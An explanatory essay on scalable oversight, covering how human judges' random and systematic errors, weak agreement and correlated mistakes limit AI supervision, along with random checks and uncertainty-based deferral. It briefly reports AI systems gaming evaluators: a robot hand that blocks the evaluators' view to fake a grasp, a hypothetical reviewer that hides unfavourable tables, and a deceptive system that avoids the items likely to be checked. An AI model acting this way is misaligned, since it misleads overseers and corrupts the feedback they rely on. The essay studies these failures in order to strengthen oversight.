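# Supervising AI systems by asking people questions, and what happens when the people are wrong

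## Why people are asked questions about AI systems, and what that assumes

Developers of AI systems correct and approve much of what those systems do by asking people about it. For example, someone picks the better of two chatbot answers, or an engineer reads an AI system's proposed change to a program and accepts or rejects it. Each such question is a query, and the person who answers it is the judge. The answers may correct a single piece of work, feed into the system's further training, or decide whether anyone gets to use the system. This arrangement is simple enough when people can read the work and tell good from bad. The research field of scalable oversight studies what to do when they can't, either because there is too much work or because it is too hard.

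The shortage is clearest in software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of that year as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. They are still a fair measure of how much code there is to read. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

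Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied code review in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%, while human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with signs of AI use and to 46% on the rest. About 80% of the changes without signs of AI use still got at least one formal review. Comments are only a proxy for attention, and Bodkin and colleagues call the decline suggestive.

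Extra reading time does not always help. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people checked machine-written summaries with no time limit and still missed over half of the critical errors.

### Training on people's choices

The standard way to train AI systems on human answers is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form, using Atari games and simulated robots. The paper's starting point was that most people can recognise a well-scrambled egg, but nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling one well.

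Their method runs three processes side by side. The system acts, and software cuts pairs of one- to two-second clips from recordings of its behavior. A person watches each pair and says which clip is better, or that the two are equally good or can't be compared. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these judgments by giving each clip a score. The system learns by trial and error to behave in ways that score highly.

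The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s, links scores to choices. Under this model, if one clip's score exceeds the other's by *d*, the chance that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make people's recorded choices most probable.

This method takes little human time because the reward model provides the feedback on everything the person never sees. Christiano and colleagues used human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. Their simulated robots learned from 700 queries each, and contractors spent three to five seconds on the average query, so a whole task took less than an hour of human time.

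Developers train chatbots in much the same way. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual sequence. The model first learns to imitate good answers that people have written. People then compare pairs of its outputs, and a reward model fitted to those comparisons guides further training. The method relies mainly on comparisons because choosing between two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Newer variants take some of the scores from other AI models, or from automatic checks where the task allows them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) observes that most providers still rely heavily on human comparisons and disclose little about how they gather them.

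### Too expensive to ask, or too hard to answer

The phrase "scalable oversight" has had two meanings. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used it for the problem of getting safe behaviour from an AI system with a "limited oversight budget". Their example is a robot that cleans an office. The real test of its work is how happy the user would be after a few hours of looking at the result in detail, but no one has time to do that for every training example. The developer therefore relies on quicker checks, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor, and a robot can pass that check by sweeping the mess under a rug. In this version of the problem, people can judge the work well if they spend enough time on it.

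*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". A few hours of careful inspection may not be enough for such systems, because the inspector lacks knowledge or ability that the system has.

Later writers mostly use the term for both problems, and *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists the expense of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of the behaviour as two sources of the difficulty. The two are still worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. A supervisor who is short of money should spend the query budget, meaning the number of human answers the scheme can afford, on the questions where answers help most, while one whose judges lack the expertise to assess the behaviour has to change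 the questions or give the judges help. Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output will overwhelm people long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand.

### A review of caffeine studies

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) contains a small example of both problems. A researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students, and gives an AI system a written plan for reviewing the evidence. The system must search the literature, discard any study with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised controlled trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks. It must then pool the results statistically and look for reasons why the studies differ.

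Much of this is easy to check, such as whether a trial ran for six weeks. Deciding whether a study contains a *clear methodological flaw* takes judgement, and the plan requires that decision for every candidate study. The system gives its reasons as it goes, for instance by quoting the passages that led it to keep a study. If the search finds 400 studies and a competent reader needs half an hour for each, checking every verdict would take 200 hours, about as long as doing that part of the review by hand. A supervisor who can make only ten queries has to choose them carefully.

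### The judge as a black box

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgement as an oracle so that they can reason about such schemes in general. In computer science, an oracle is a black box that takes a question and returns an answer in one step. The simplest human oracle is a fixed function, meaning the judge always gives the same yes-or-no answer to the same question. The more realistic kind is random. The judge says yes to a question *q* with probability *p*(*q*), independently each time it is asked. In the caffeine review, the system has to estimate how likely a human rater is to call a given study flawed. An estimate of 3/4 means that about a quarter of raters would be expected not to call it flawed.

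Real judges' answers look more like the results of a probabilistic process than of a fixed function. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then compared them again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in only 17 of 29 where their original preference had been slight. Experts also differ from one another. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, more often on law and science than on the arts.

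A single number *p*(*q*) doesn't distinguish a person who wavers from a panel whose members hold firm but different views. Casper and colleagues separate the two by writing the answer as a function of the person, the example shown and random noise. Asking the same person repeatedly can average out wavering, but it can't reveal what someone else would have said. It also assumes that the noise is drawn afresh each time, which is an idealisation because people remember what they answered a minute ago. In practice, repeating a query usually means finding another person.

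### Being wrong at random and being wrong every time

The discussion so far covers only variation in judges' answers, not error. A judge can be wrong only if there is a ground truth, a correct answer that holds whether or not anyone can find it in practice.

At a school sports day with no electronic timer, parents at the finish line time the 100 metres by stopwatch. The ground truth is the winner's actual time, and the query budget is the number of parents with a stopwatch. Some parents press the button a little early and others a little late. This is random error, which varies from one reading to the next, so the average of a dozen watches will usually be closer to the truth than any one of them. But if all the parents start their watches when they hear the gun, every watch starts late, because sound takes about three tenths of a second to travel 100 metres, and every recorded time is too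 short. This is systematic error. Adding fifty more parents would not correct it, but would make the school more confident in the wrong time.

On a yes-or-no question, adding judges to a panel makes its majority answer more likely to be right if more than half of all potential judges would answer correctly, and more likely to be wrong if fewer than half would.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which makes about one answer in twenty wrong even when the choice is obvious. This is a reasonable model of slips and lapses, but it leaves out mistakes that judges share. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error. Casper and colleagues give an example from chatbot training,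 where annotators asked to pick text that satisfies certain constraints can come to favour evasive answers.

Some questions have a less certain right answer than who won a sprint. UK AISI assumes that the quality of an output is knowable in theory, even if no judge can discern it at the time. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) try to define the right answer to a question about values as the one a person would give if they had their biases pointed out to them, all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. They concede that this may not be well defined for actual human beings. Whether a study has a "clear methodological flaw" falls somewhere in between, because whether a trial assigned its students at random is a fact, but how much sloppiness counts as a clear flaw is partly convention. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the oracle's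 answers define what is correct, so the judge in their main model cannot be mistaken. They include a judge who gets some queries wrong among their open problems.

### Three assumptions

Anyone who trains or approves an AI system using people's answers relies on those people to be competent and consistent, and on the system being unable to steer them towards questions they would get wrong.

Competence here means usually being right on the questions asked. Irving and Askell give several reasons why people fall short of it, including bias, missing knowledge (ruling on medical malpractice may take both medicine and law) and problems with too many interacting parts, such as designing the best transit system for a city. The same person can be competent on one question and incompetent on the next. A rater who could never assess the whole caffeine review may easily say whether one trial used a control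 group, which is why so much effort goes into replacing hard questions with easier ones. Conversely, a psychologist who is good at spotting small samples may overlook the same misused statistical test in study after study.

Consistency means giving the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded. Irving and Askell expect wording to matter, and suggest that people may answer more accurately when they see an argument along with the choice than when they are only asked which option they prefer. In the caffeine review, "Does this study have a clear flaw?" and "Should this study stay in?" ought to get opposite answers. If a judge says yes to both, whoever wrote the question decides the outcome. Consistent answers don't prove competence, even when people agree as closely as the parents at the finish line do.

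Whether people's answers can steer a system depends on the system as well as the judge. Rare mistakes would do limited harm if they were unrelated to what the system does. But training rewards whatever the judge approves of, including work approved by mistake. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. It instead learned to place itself between the evaluators and the object, because from their viewpoint this looked the same as reaching for it. A system can do this without intending to deceive. Irving and Askell point out that a system that learns from human answers may have no notion of truth apart from what people say is best.

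The caffeine reviewer has many opportunities to do this, since it chooses which passages of a study the judge reads. Suppose raters tend to miss a high dropout rate when it appears only in a table at the back. Reviews that quote the abstract and leave out the table will win more approval, and training will favour them. A judge who errs on 2% of studies picked at random could err on most of the studies such a system presents.

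## Choosing the form of the question and combining several answers

A supervisor can ask in several ways for a person's view of one study in the caffeine review, and each way demands something different of that person. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) formally defines ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations. A supervisor can also ask the person to rule an answer out, which is less common but can work when the person knows less.

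| Form of query | In the caffeine review | What the judge must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | How sound is this study, from 1 to 10? | Keep the same scale in mind from one study to the next |
| Comparison | Which of these two studies is sounder? | Tell better from worse with both in view |
| Correction | Improve this verdict on the study. | Find a fault and know something better |
| Demonstration | Write the verdict yourself. | Do the task well |
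| Ruling out | Is the main flaw a statistical one? | Know one field well enough to say no |

Ratings depend on each judge's private scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators judged aesthetic quality both by scoring single items and by comparing pairs. When they scored single items, one annotator's average was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores at the extreme ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Each annotator's ranking was closer to the group's when they compared pairs. People can also apply their own scale inconsistently. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants often gave different ratings to stretches of behaviour that had earned about the same true reward.

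Asking people to compare two items avoids the need for a rating scale, but it doesn't show whether either one is good enough to keep. The form of the question can also change people's judgments. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored chatbot answers from 1 to 7, either one at a time or in pairs. The two sets of scores were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons, perhaps because people attend to different qualities when they see two answers together. It isn't obvious which set is closer to what they think.

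Corrections and demonstrations can carry more information per query than comparisons, because the judge chooses among more possibilities. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. If two paths both reach the goal and a person prefers the one around the rug to the one across it, the robot learns about the rug but not the goal. If the person demonstrates a path instead, the robot learns about both, because the person chose that path from all the possible ones.

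Metz and colleagues compared six forms of feedback in ten simulated environments, and no form was best in all of them. Demonstrations did best in one swimming task, while descriptions of which kinds of situation are good or bad generally did best elsewhere. But software generated all of the feedback from the true reward, so the experiment measured how much a system can learn from each form when the judge is competent. It did not test which forms people are competent to answer.

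### Asking specialists what the answer is not

A demonstration needs someone who can do the whole task, and for some tasks there may be no such person. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a way to measure an AI system's accuracy on such tasks. Its example is a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient but can rule out a heart condition.

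Suppose each question has *K* possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For every question, the supervisor picks one specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer lies in that field. If the specialist says yes, the supervisor knows the correct answer. Otherwise, the supervisor rules out that specialist's option and checks whether the AI system chose it.

If the system's answer is correct, it can't be the one that the specialist ruled out. If the system's answer is wrong, it is one of *K* − 1 wrong options, and the specialist's no falls on it with probability 1/(*K* − 1). Let *A* be the system's accuracy and *s* the share of questions on which the system avoided the ruled-out option. On average,

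*s* = *A* + (1 − *A*) × (*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1),

which rearranges to

*A* = (*K* − 1)*s* − (*K* − 2).

If a system avoids the ruled-out answer 94% of the time on four-option questions, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.94 − 2, or 82%. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would average to the true accuracy over many repetitions, even though nobody knew the right answer to any of the questions.

However, ruling out one option gives less information than identifying the correct answer. Yin and colleagues show that matching the precision of one correct answer takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* exclusions, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the system's accuracy. That is 3.5 exclusions for a system that is 80% accurate on four-option questions, and 71 for one that is 20% accurate on sixteen-option questions. Yin and colleagues therefore also combine the estimate from exclusions with the estimate from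 any available correct answers, giving more weight to the more precise one.

They tested the formulas on standard question sets whose answers they already knew. On the ten-option set MMLU-Pro, a small OpenAI model scored 77.97% when they marked it on every question. Estimates from 300 exclusions averaged 77.0%, but with a standard deviation of 12.5 points across three runs. Combining 300 correct answers with 2,700 exclusions gave 77.97%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The exact match is luck, but across the benchmarks the combined estimate was on average closer to the full score than the estimate from correct answers alone. The method did poorly on a set of 496 Japanese company reports with sixteen industries to choose from, where exclusions gave an estimate of 11%, with a typical error of about 16 points, and correct answers gave 19%.

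Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to guide two programs that search automatically for better ways of chaining AI calls. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on science, mathematics and medical questions. For each search, they tried both the raw share *s* and the corrected accuracy as the score and reported whichever did better, which biases the reported results somewhat upward.

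Software, not specialists, produced the exclusions in these experiments from the known correct answers, so the experiments tested the formula but not the doctors. The formula works only if the supervisor chooses the specialist at random. If people could instead exclude whichever option looked most obviously wrong, the system would avoid that option even when it answered incorrectly, and the estimate would be too high.

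The method also needs every exclusion to be correct. Suppose a system is 80% accurate on ten-option questions, and 5% of the exclusions rule out the correct answer, regardless of whether the system got the question right. The estimated accuracy falls to 45%, and collecting more exclusions makes the supervisor more confident in that figure without correcting it. If the specialists make those mistakes only on questions that the system also gets wrong, say because both miss the same rare disease, the estimate rises to 85%. Yin and colleagues point to existing methods for biased or noisy exclusions, which would need some knowledge of how the specialists err.

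### The usual model of a fallible judge

Most work on learning from people assumes a particular kind of error. Jeon and colleagues treat every form of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and assume that people choose better options more often. If option *c* has value *r*(*c*), the probability that a person picks it is

P(*c*) = e^(*βr*(*c*)) / Σ e^(*βr*(*c*′)),

where the sum runs over all the options. This is the Boltzmann model, also known as noisy rationality. The number *β* measures how reliable the person is. At zero the person picks at random, and as *β* grows the person almost always picks the best option. With two options and *β* = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model from the previous section.

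For a comparison, the set of options is the pair on the screen. For a demonstration, it is everything the person could have done, and for a press of the off switch, it is stopping the robot or letting it carry on. Under this model, a larger set can make the person much less likely to pick the best option. Someone who picks an option worth 3 over one worth 0 about 95% of the time, as in the earlier Bradley–Terry example, has only a 17% chance of picking it from among a hundred others worth 0.

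Jeon and colleagues warn that a system can be wrong about which options the person considered. Suppose a judge corrects only one sentence of a verdict on a caffeine study. A system that is built on the assumption that the judge considered every possible correction will treat the rest of the verdict as correct, even though the judge may not have read it.

A more serious gap is that the Boltzmann model can't represent a judge who reliably prefers the much worse of two options. Whenever *β* is above zero, the model treats the better option as the more likely choice, which implies that the most common answer will be right if enough people reply. It also implies that mistakes happen mostly between options of nearly equal value. If raters always overlook dropout rates in a table at the back, a system that uses this model will infer that dropout doesn't matter, and each answer will strengthen that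 inference.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) add, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, that an answer may not express a preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that small changes of wording can reverse a choice. If someone picks answer A in 75% of settings, the model treats this as a mild preference for A. But the person might be picking whichever answer is on the left, and A might have been there three times out of four. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a more elaborate model could describe such patterns, but object that the cases need different remedies. The supervisor should discard an answer with no opinion behind it, but rewrite a question whose wording decides the result.

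### How much people agree

Two people who guess between two options agree half the time, so the raw percentage of agreement can mislead. Researchers often report a statistic called kappa instead, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

In recent papers, agreement between people varies widely with the task. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56% of the time, and a statistic similar to kappa was 0.12. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), ten people compared replies to people with dementia, with three judging each pair of replies, and their kappa was 0.52. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) gave three annotators a detailed protocol for comparing answers on four criteria. Their kappa was 0.71, and all three gave the same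 label to 70 of 100 items.

Agreement between raters can depend as much on the question as on the material. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated the same 60 examples of emotional support from chatbots on three qualities. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.80 for how well a reply soothed the user, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsement. With so few examples, the last figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

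People also disagree with themselves. When the ten people mentioned in the previous section repeated their comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, they chose the same side again in only 34 of the 46 cases where they had called one answer much better. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two public collections of ratings on a 100-point scale, looking for pairs of identical or similar items that the same person had rated. They counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent, and found one in about 20% of pairs in one collection and 36% in the other. Some of those gaps may be reasonable, since similar items can differ in ways that matter, but others are hard to defend. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harmfulness, and a reworded version 0.

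These lapses did not cancel out, because people with more inconsistent ratings also judged content less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't prove that the consistent raters were right, because someone who marks everything 100 is also perfectly consistent.

A supervisor can still use repetition to check whether an annotator is careful. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares two ways of monitoring a paid annotator: checking some of the answers against an expert's, and slipping in the same question twice. When the options are nearly equal, a careful annotator will often disagree with the expert, so a mismatch is weak evidence of carelessness. A careful annotator should still give the same answer twice, which makes the repeated question the better test over a wide range of conditions. But an annotator who always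 picks the longer answer would pass it every time. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would also pass, even if the supervisor meant something else.

The rate at which two people agree also can't show, by itself, whether they are usually right or usually wrong. Suppose two judges each have probability *p* of being right on a yes-or-no question, independently of each other. The probability that they agree, because both are right or both are wrong, is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². They agree 58% of the time if each is right 70% of the time, and also if each is right only 30% of the time. The experts who compared AI-written research reports agreed on 71.4% of them, which on these assumptions could mean that each was right 83% of the time or 17% of the time. The lower figure is implausible, but ruling it out takes evidence other than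 the agreement rate.

### What a larger panel adds

The usual response to unreliable judges is to ask several and go with the majority. If *n* judges answer independently and each is right with probability *p*, the chance that exactly *k* of them are right is

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of *n*. Adding this up for every *k* above half gives the chance of a correct majority.

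| Each judge is right | 1 judge | 11 judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 70% | 92% | over 99.99% |
| 40% of the time | 40% | 25% | 2% |

The top row gives a strong reason to ask more people. But in the bottom row, where each judge does only somewhat worse than chance, a panel of 101 is almost always wrong.

In practice the two rows can be mixed. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time on three-quarters of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest, which contain a trap. Their average accuracy is still 70%. But a panel of eleven will get nearly every ordinary question right and nearly every trap question wrong, so its accuracy is 75%, not 92%, and adding judges won't raise it. The panel is also close to unanimous on the trap questions, so the size of the majority can't be used to detect these errors.

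Correlation is another way to describe the same problem. If *r* is the correlation between any two judges' errors, averaging *n* answers reduces the variance only as much as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges would. With *r* = 0.2, a panel of 101 counts as 101/21, or about five. A thousand judges would also count as about five, since the formula can never exceed 1/*r*. In the example with the trap questions the correlation is 0.57, so a panel of any size is worth fewer than two independent judges. The formula describes the spread of an average and gives only a rough guide to majority votes, but the ceiling is real in both cases.

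People who evaluate AI systems are likely to make correlated errors. Casper and colleagues mention common misconceptions and false memories, and note that people increasingly pass such work on to chatbots. If half a panel consults the same chatbot, those evaluators are likely to repeat its mistakes. Recruitment can also make errors more correlated. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI described choosing evaluators partly for their agreement with its researchers' judgements, which would tend to bring in people who share the researchers' blind spots.

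The kind of judge a supervisor adds can therefore matter more than the number. If all the psychologists on a panel misread the same statistical test, adding one statistician may help more than adding fifty psychologists, provided the majority can't outvote the statistician. UK AISI lists several alternatives to a simple vote as open research questions, including giving more weight to confident judges and letting judges confer before they answer. Weighting by confidence helps if people are less sure when they are wrong, but on a trap question they may be just as sure. Discussing such a question could expose the mistake or spread it to other judges.

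### Two worlds with the same answers

There is a simple argument that answers alone can't reveal where the judges go wrong, no matter how many well-chosen questions a supervisor asks.

Suppose that forty of the studies in the caffeine review lost many of their participants, and that judges see no flaw in them. Consider two possible cases: the losses ruined the studies and the judges are wrong, or the losses did no harm and the judges are right. Everything else is the same in both cases, including how the judges respond to any question in any wording. The supervisor will then see the same pattern of answers in both cases, even after repeating queries, changing their order or choosing each one based on earlier replies.

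Any procedure that uses only those answers therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. If it keeps a given study among the forty with probability *x*, it makes a mistake with probability *x* in the first world and 1 − *x* in the second. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more, so no procedure can guarantee better results than random guessing on the questions where the worlds differ.

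Changing the form of the question doesn't by itself correct judges' mistaken beliefs. Judges who wrongly think it is harmless for participants to drop out of a study will make the same mistake whether they are asked to rate, compare or correct studies, or to write their own reviews. A new form helps only if it changes which mistakes people make, for instance by showing them the table of dropouts. Even then, the supervisor needs a reason to trust the new answers over the old ones.

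*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a version of this for systems that learn from rewards. It assumes that the reward a system observes can differ from the true one, because a sensor is faulty or someone has deceived the human supervisor. For any world with true rewards between 0 and 1, the paper constructs a second in which each true reward is subtracted from 1, so a situation worth 0.9 is worth 0.1. The corruption is also reversed, so the system observes the same rewards in both worlds.

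Over 100 steps, a system's true rewards in the two worlds must add up to 100. Suppose the best possible behaviour in the first world earns 90 and the worst earns 10, and that the second world is the same but with the best and worst behaviours swapped. A system that earns 80 in the first world falls only 10 short of the best, but it earns 20 in the second and falls 70 short. Its average shortfall is 40, which is half the gap between best and worst. Every other system has the same average, so every system falls at least 40 short in one of the two worlds. Everitt and colleagues conclude that if any kind of corruption is possible, no system can guarantee that its worst shortfall will be less than half the largest shortfall any system could have.

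*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) extends the problem to everything people do. It describes a person by a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all of the person's biases. Someone who wants to be healthy and is fairly good at getting what they want will exercise, but so will someone who wants to be unhealthy and is equally good at getting the opposite of what they want. In general, reversing both the reward and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because the argument holds even when the observer can predict every action perfectly.

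Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler descriptions doesn't rule out the second one, even though it seems perverse. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the description. A program for the reversed pair needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so it is about as short as the original. Some absurd descriptions are among the shortest of all, such as a person who wants nothing and just happens to act this way, or one who wants exactly whatever they do and so never makes a mistake. A realistic description would have to include a lot of detail about human bias, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate as opposed to wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is therefore longer than the absurd ones, though they conjecture this last step rather than prove it. The results also depend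 on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which any chosen description is short.

### What can break the tie

Both papers conclude that the missing information has to come from outside the data. One option is to assume it. The Boltzmann model assumes that people choose the better option more often than not, which rules out the world with the mistaken judges. Majority voting relies on the same assumption. It may well be true of most questions, but the answers can't confirm it.

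Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because they concern what people want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. They observe that people constantly judge one another irrational, and often agree about it. Since the impossibility result applies to people as well as machines, they infer that people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation. If someone could write a few of these down, a system might be able to work out the rest from behaviour.

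A supervisor can also assume that the damage is limited. Everitt and colleagues consider the case where designers know that some situations are free of corruption and that at most a fixed number of the others are affected. For queries, this would mean that the supervisor can trust the answers to some questions and knows the maximum number of the rest that the judges get wrong. The supervisor still wouldn't know which answers are wrong, so it would need a procedure that can tolerate a small number of errors. Everitt and colleagues show that even under strong simplifying assumptions, a system that reasons carefully about probabilities to allow for the corruption can do almost as badly as possible. Richer sources of information sometimes solve the problem, especially when a system can learn about one situation from evidence gathered in another.

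The other way to break the tie is to find evidence that doesn't depend on the same judges. In the caffeine review, a statistician could obtain the data on the students who dropped out and see whether including them changes the result. A supervisor who can arrange a few such checks should use them on a random sample of the studies the system actually presents, since training may have made the judges' mistakes more common among those studies. If the judges are wrong about 5% of them, 59 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one mistake. If the checks find no mistakes, the supervisor can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 5% for studies of that kind.

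That confidence doesn't automatically carry over to questions nobody can check. The statistician can find out whether the missing students change the result, but not how large a change counts as a clear flaw. The supervisor has to choose that standard, and more queries will show only what standard the judges already use.

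## Deciding when the system should ask

A supervisor with a limited query budget can use random checks like the statistician's, which work well when faults are common. The supervisor can also have the system ask for help when it is uncertain or before any action that may be irreversible. Asking when uncertain relies on the system to know when it might be wrong, and asking before irreversible actions relies on someone to recognise those actions in advance.

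### Checking at random

If a fraction *f* of a system's work is faulty, a random check misses the faults with probability 1 − *f*, and *m* independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − *f*)^*m*. The chance of catching at least one fault is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*.

If 1% of items are faulty, checking 300 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty item. If only one in 10,000 is faulty, it takes about 30,000 checks to have the same chance. At half an hour each, as in the caffeine review, those checks would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work.

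Random checks that catch one fault can also miss many others. If 100 items in a batch of 10,000 are faulty, 300 random checks will find about three of them. The supervisor can use that result to decide whether to trust the batch, but about 97 faults will remain.

The formula assumes that people recognise a fault when they see it, and that the system can't tell which items they will check. The second assumption may not hold for a deceptive system. If people miss half the faults through random lapses of attention, doubling the number of checks will make up for it, but no number of checks will reveal a kind of fault they never recognise.

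Rare faults matter most when they do a lot of harm. Suppose 1% of items contain a fault that does one unit of harm, and one in 10,000 contains a fault that does 1,000 units. The rare faults do ten times as much harm in total, yet 300 random checks have only a 3% chance of including one. Nayebi (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves a general result of this kind: when a system faces a very large number of possible situations, a limited number of samples will systematically under-represent the rare ones that cause large losses. Nayebi concludes that oversight should concentrate on the safety-critical parts of the work rather than cover everything evenly. If the supervisor knows that all the serious faults lie in a particular 1% of the work, such as payments, then one in 100 items there has such a fault, and 300 random checks there have about a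 95% chance of including one.

### Asking when the system is uncertain

People can have much less to check when a system can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much human review different AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, need to reach a given level of reliability. The agents audited hospital records, answering questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated their confidence in each answer. An oversight policy then determined which answers to accept and which to send to a clinician. For each agent, the researchers looked for the policy that met a reliability target and required the least human review, then tested it on cases they hadn't used to choose it.

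The study compared 16 agents on 750 cases. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%. Scale AI's summary of the work, *Introducing READY*, adds that accuracy and the ability to pick out cases for review were almost uncorrelated across the 16 agents. Qwen-3.7-Plus had one of the lowest accuracies but the best signal for when to involve a person.

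These figures rest on an unmeasured assumption that human review gives the right answer 90% of the time. If so, GPT-5.4 would reach 76% with clinicians reviewing less than 4% of cases if they were sent only its mistakes, or about 19% if cases were chosen at random. The reported shares of cases reviewed are higher than both, probably because a policy has to exceed the target by a statistical margin on the unused cases. Once the target reached about 85%, every agent needed review of every case.

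A system that asks only when it is uncertain won't ask about the mistakes it makes confidently. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes one way these mistakes arise, using the example of a self-driving car trained in a simulator that contains no ambulances. On a real road, the car's software can't distinguish a street with an ambulance from an ordinary one, so it is equally confident in both cases and keeps driving when it should pull over. More training in the same simulator won't correct this.

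They call a situation, as the agent perceives it, a blind spot if the agent's action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look the same to it. A single report of an unacceptable action therefore proves that there is a blind spot, but reports of acceptable actions can't rule one out, however many there are. If one in 1,000 apparently ordinary streets has an ambulance on it, a person who checks 300 of them has a 74% chance of seeing no ambulance.

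Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed training a separate model on human feedback to predict the agent's blind spots, so that it can ask for help there. This works only if the blind spots correlate with something the agent can perceive. For example, a self-driving car may have no concept of an ambulance but still register that a vehicle is unusually large. In two simple games, with software in place of the human, the method predicted blind spots better than the alternatives they tried.

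A system that learns to predict judges' answers can also miss mistakes they all make, because it will be uncertain where they disagree and confident where they agree. In the caffeine review, judges who always overlook dropout rates are easy to predict, so the system has no reason to ask about those rates.

Current AI agents often fail without warning. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied the records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 29 runs an agent or an automatic check flagged a problem, and in another 14 an agent expressed doubt. The other 52 had no such signal that could have prompted a question. Yet 68 of the 95 runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, which an outside reader could have found. The agents acted on it in only seven. An AI model made these classifications, and Wang and colleagues had not yet compared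 them with human ones.

### Asking before an irreversible action

Checking finished work is too late if the damage is permanent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person "in the loop" has no meaningful control if they see the wrong evidence or arrive after the consequential change. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers who used software agents tried to prevent problems through planning and settings, but they did little monitoring in real time and reviewed the work after it was finished.

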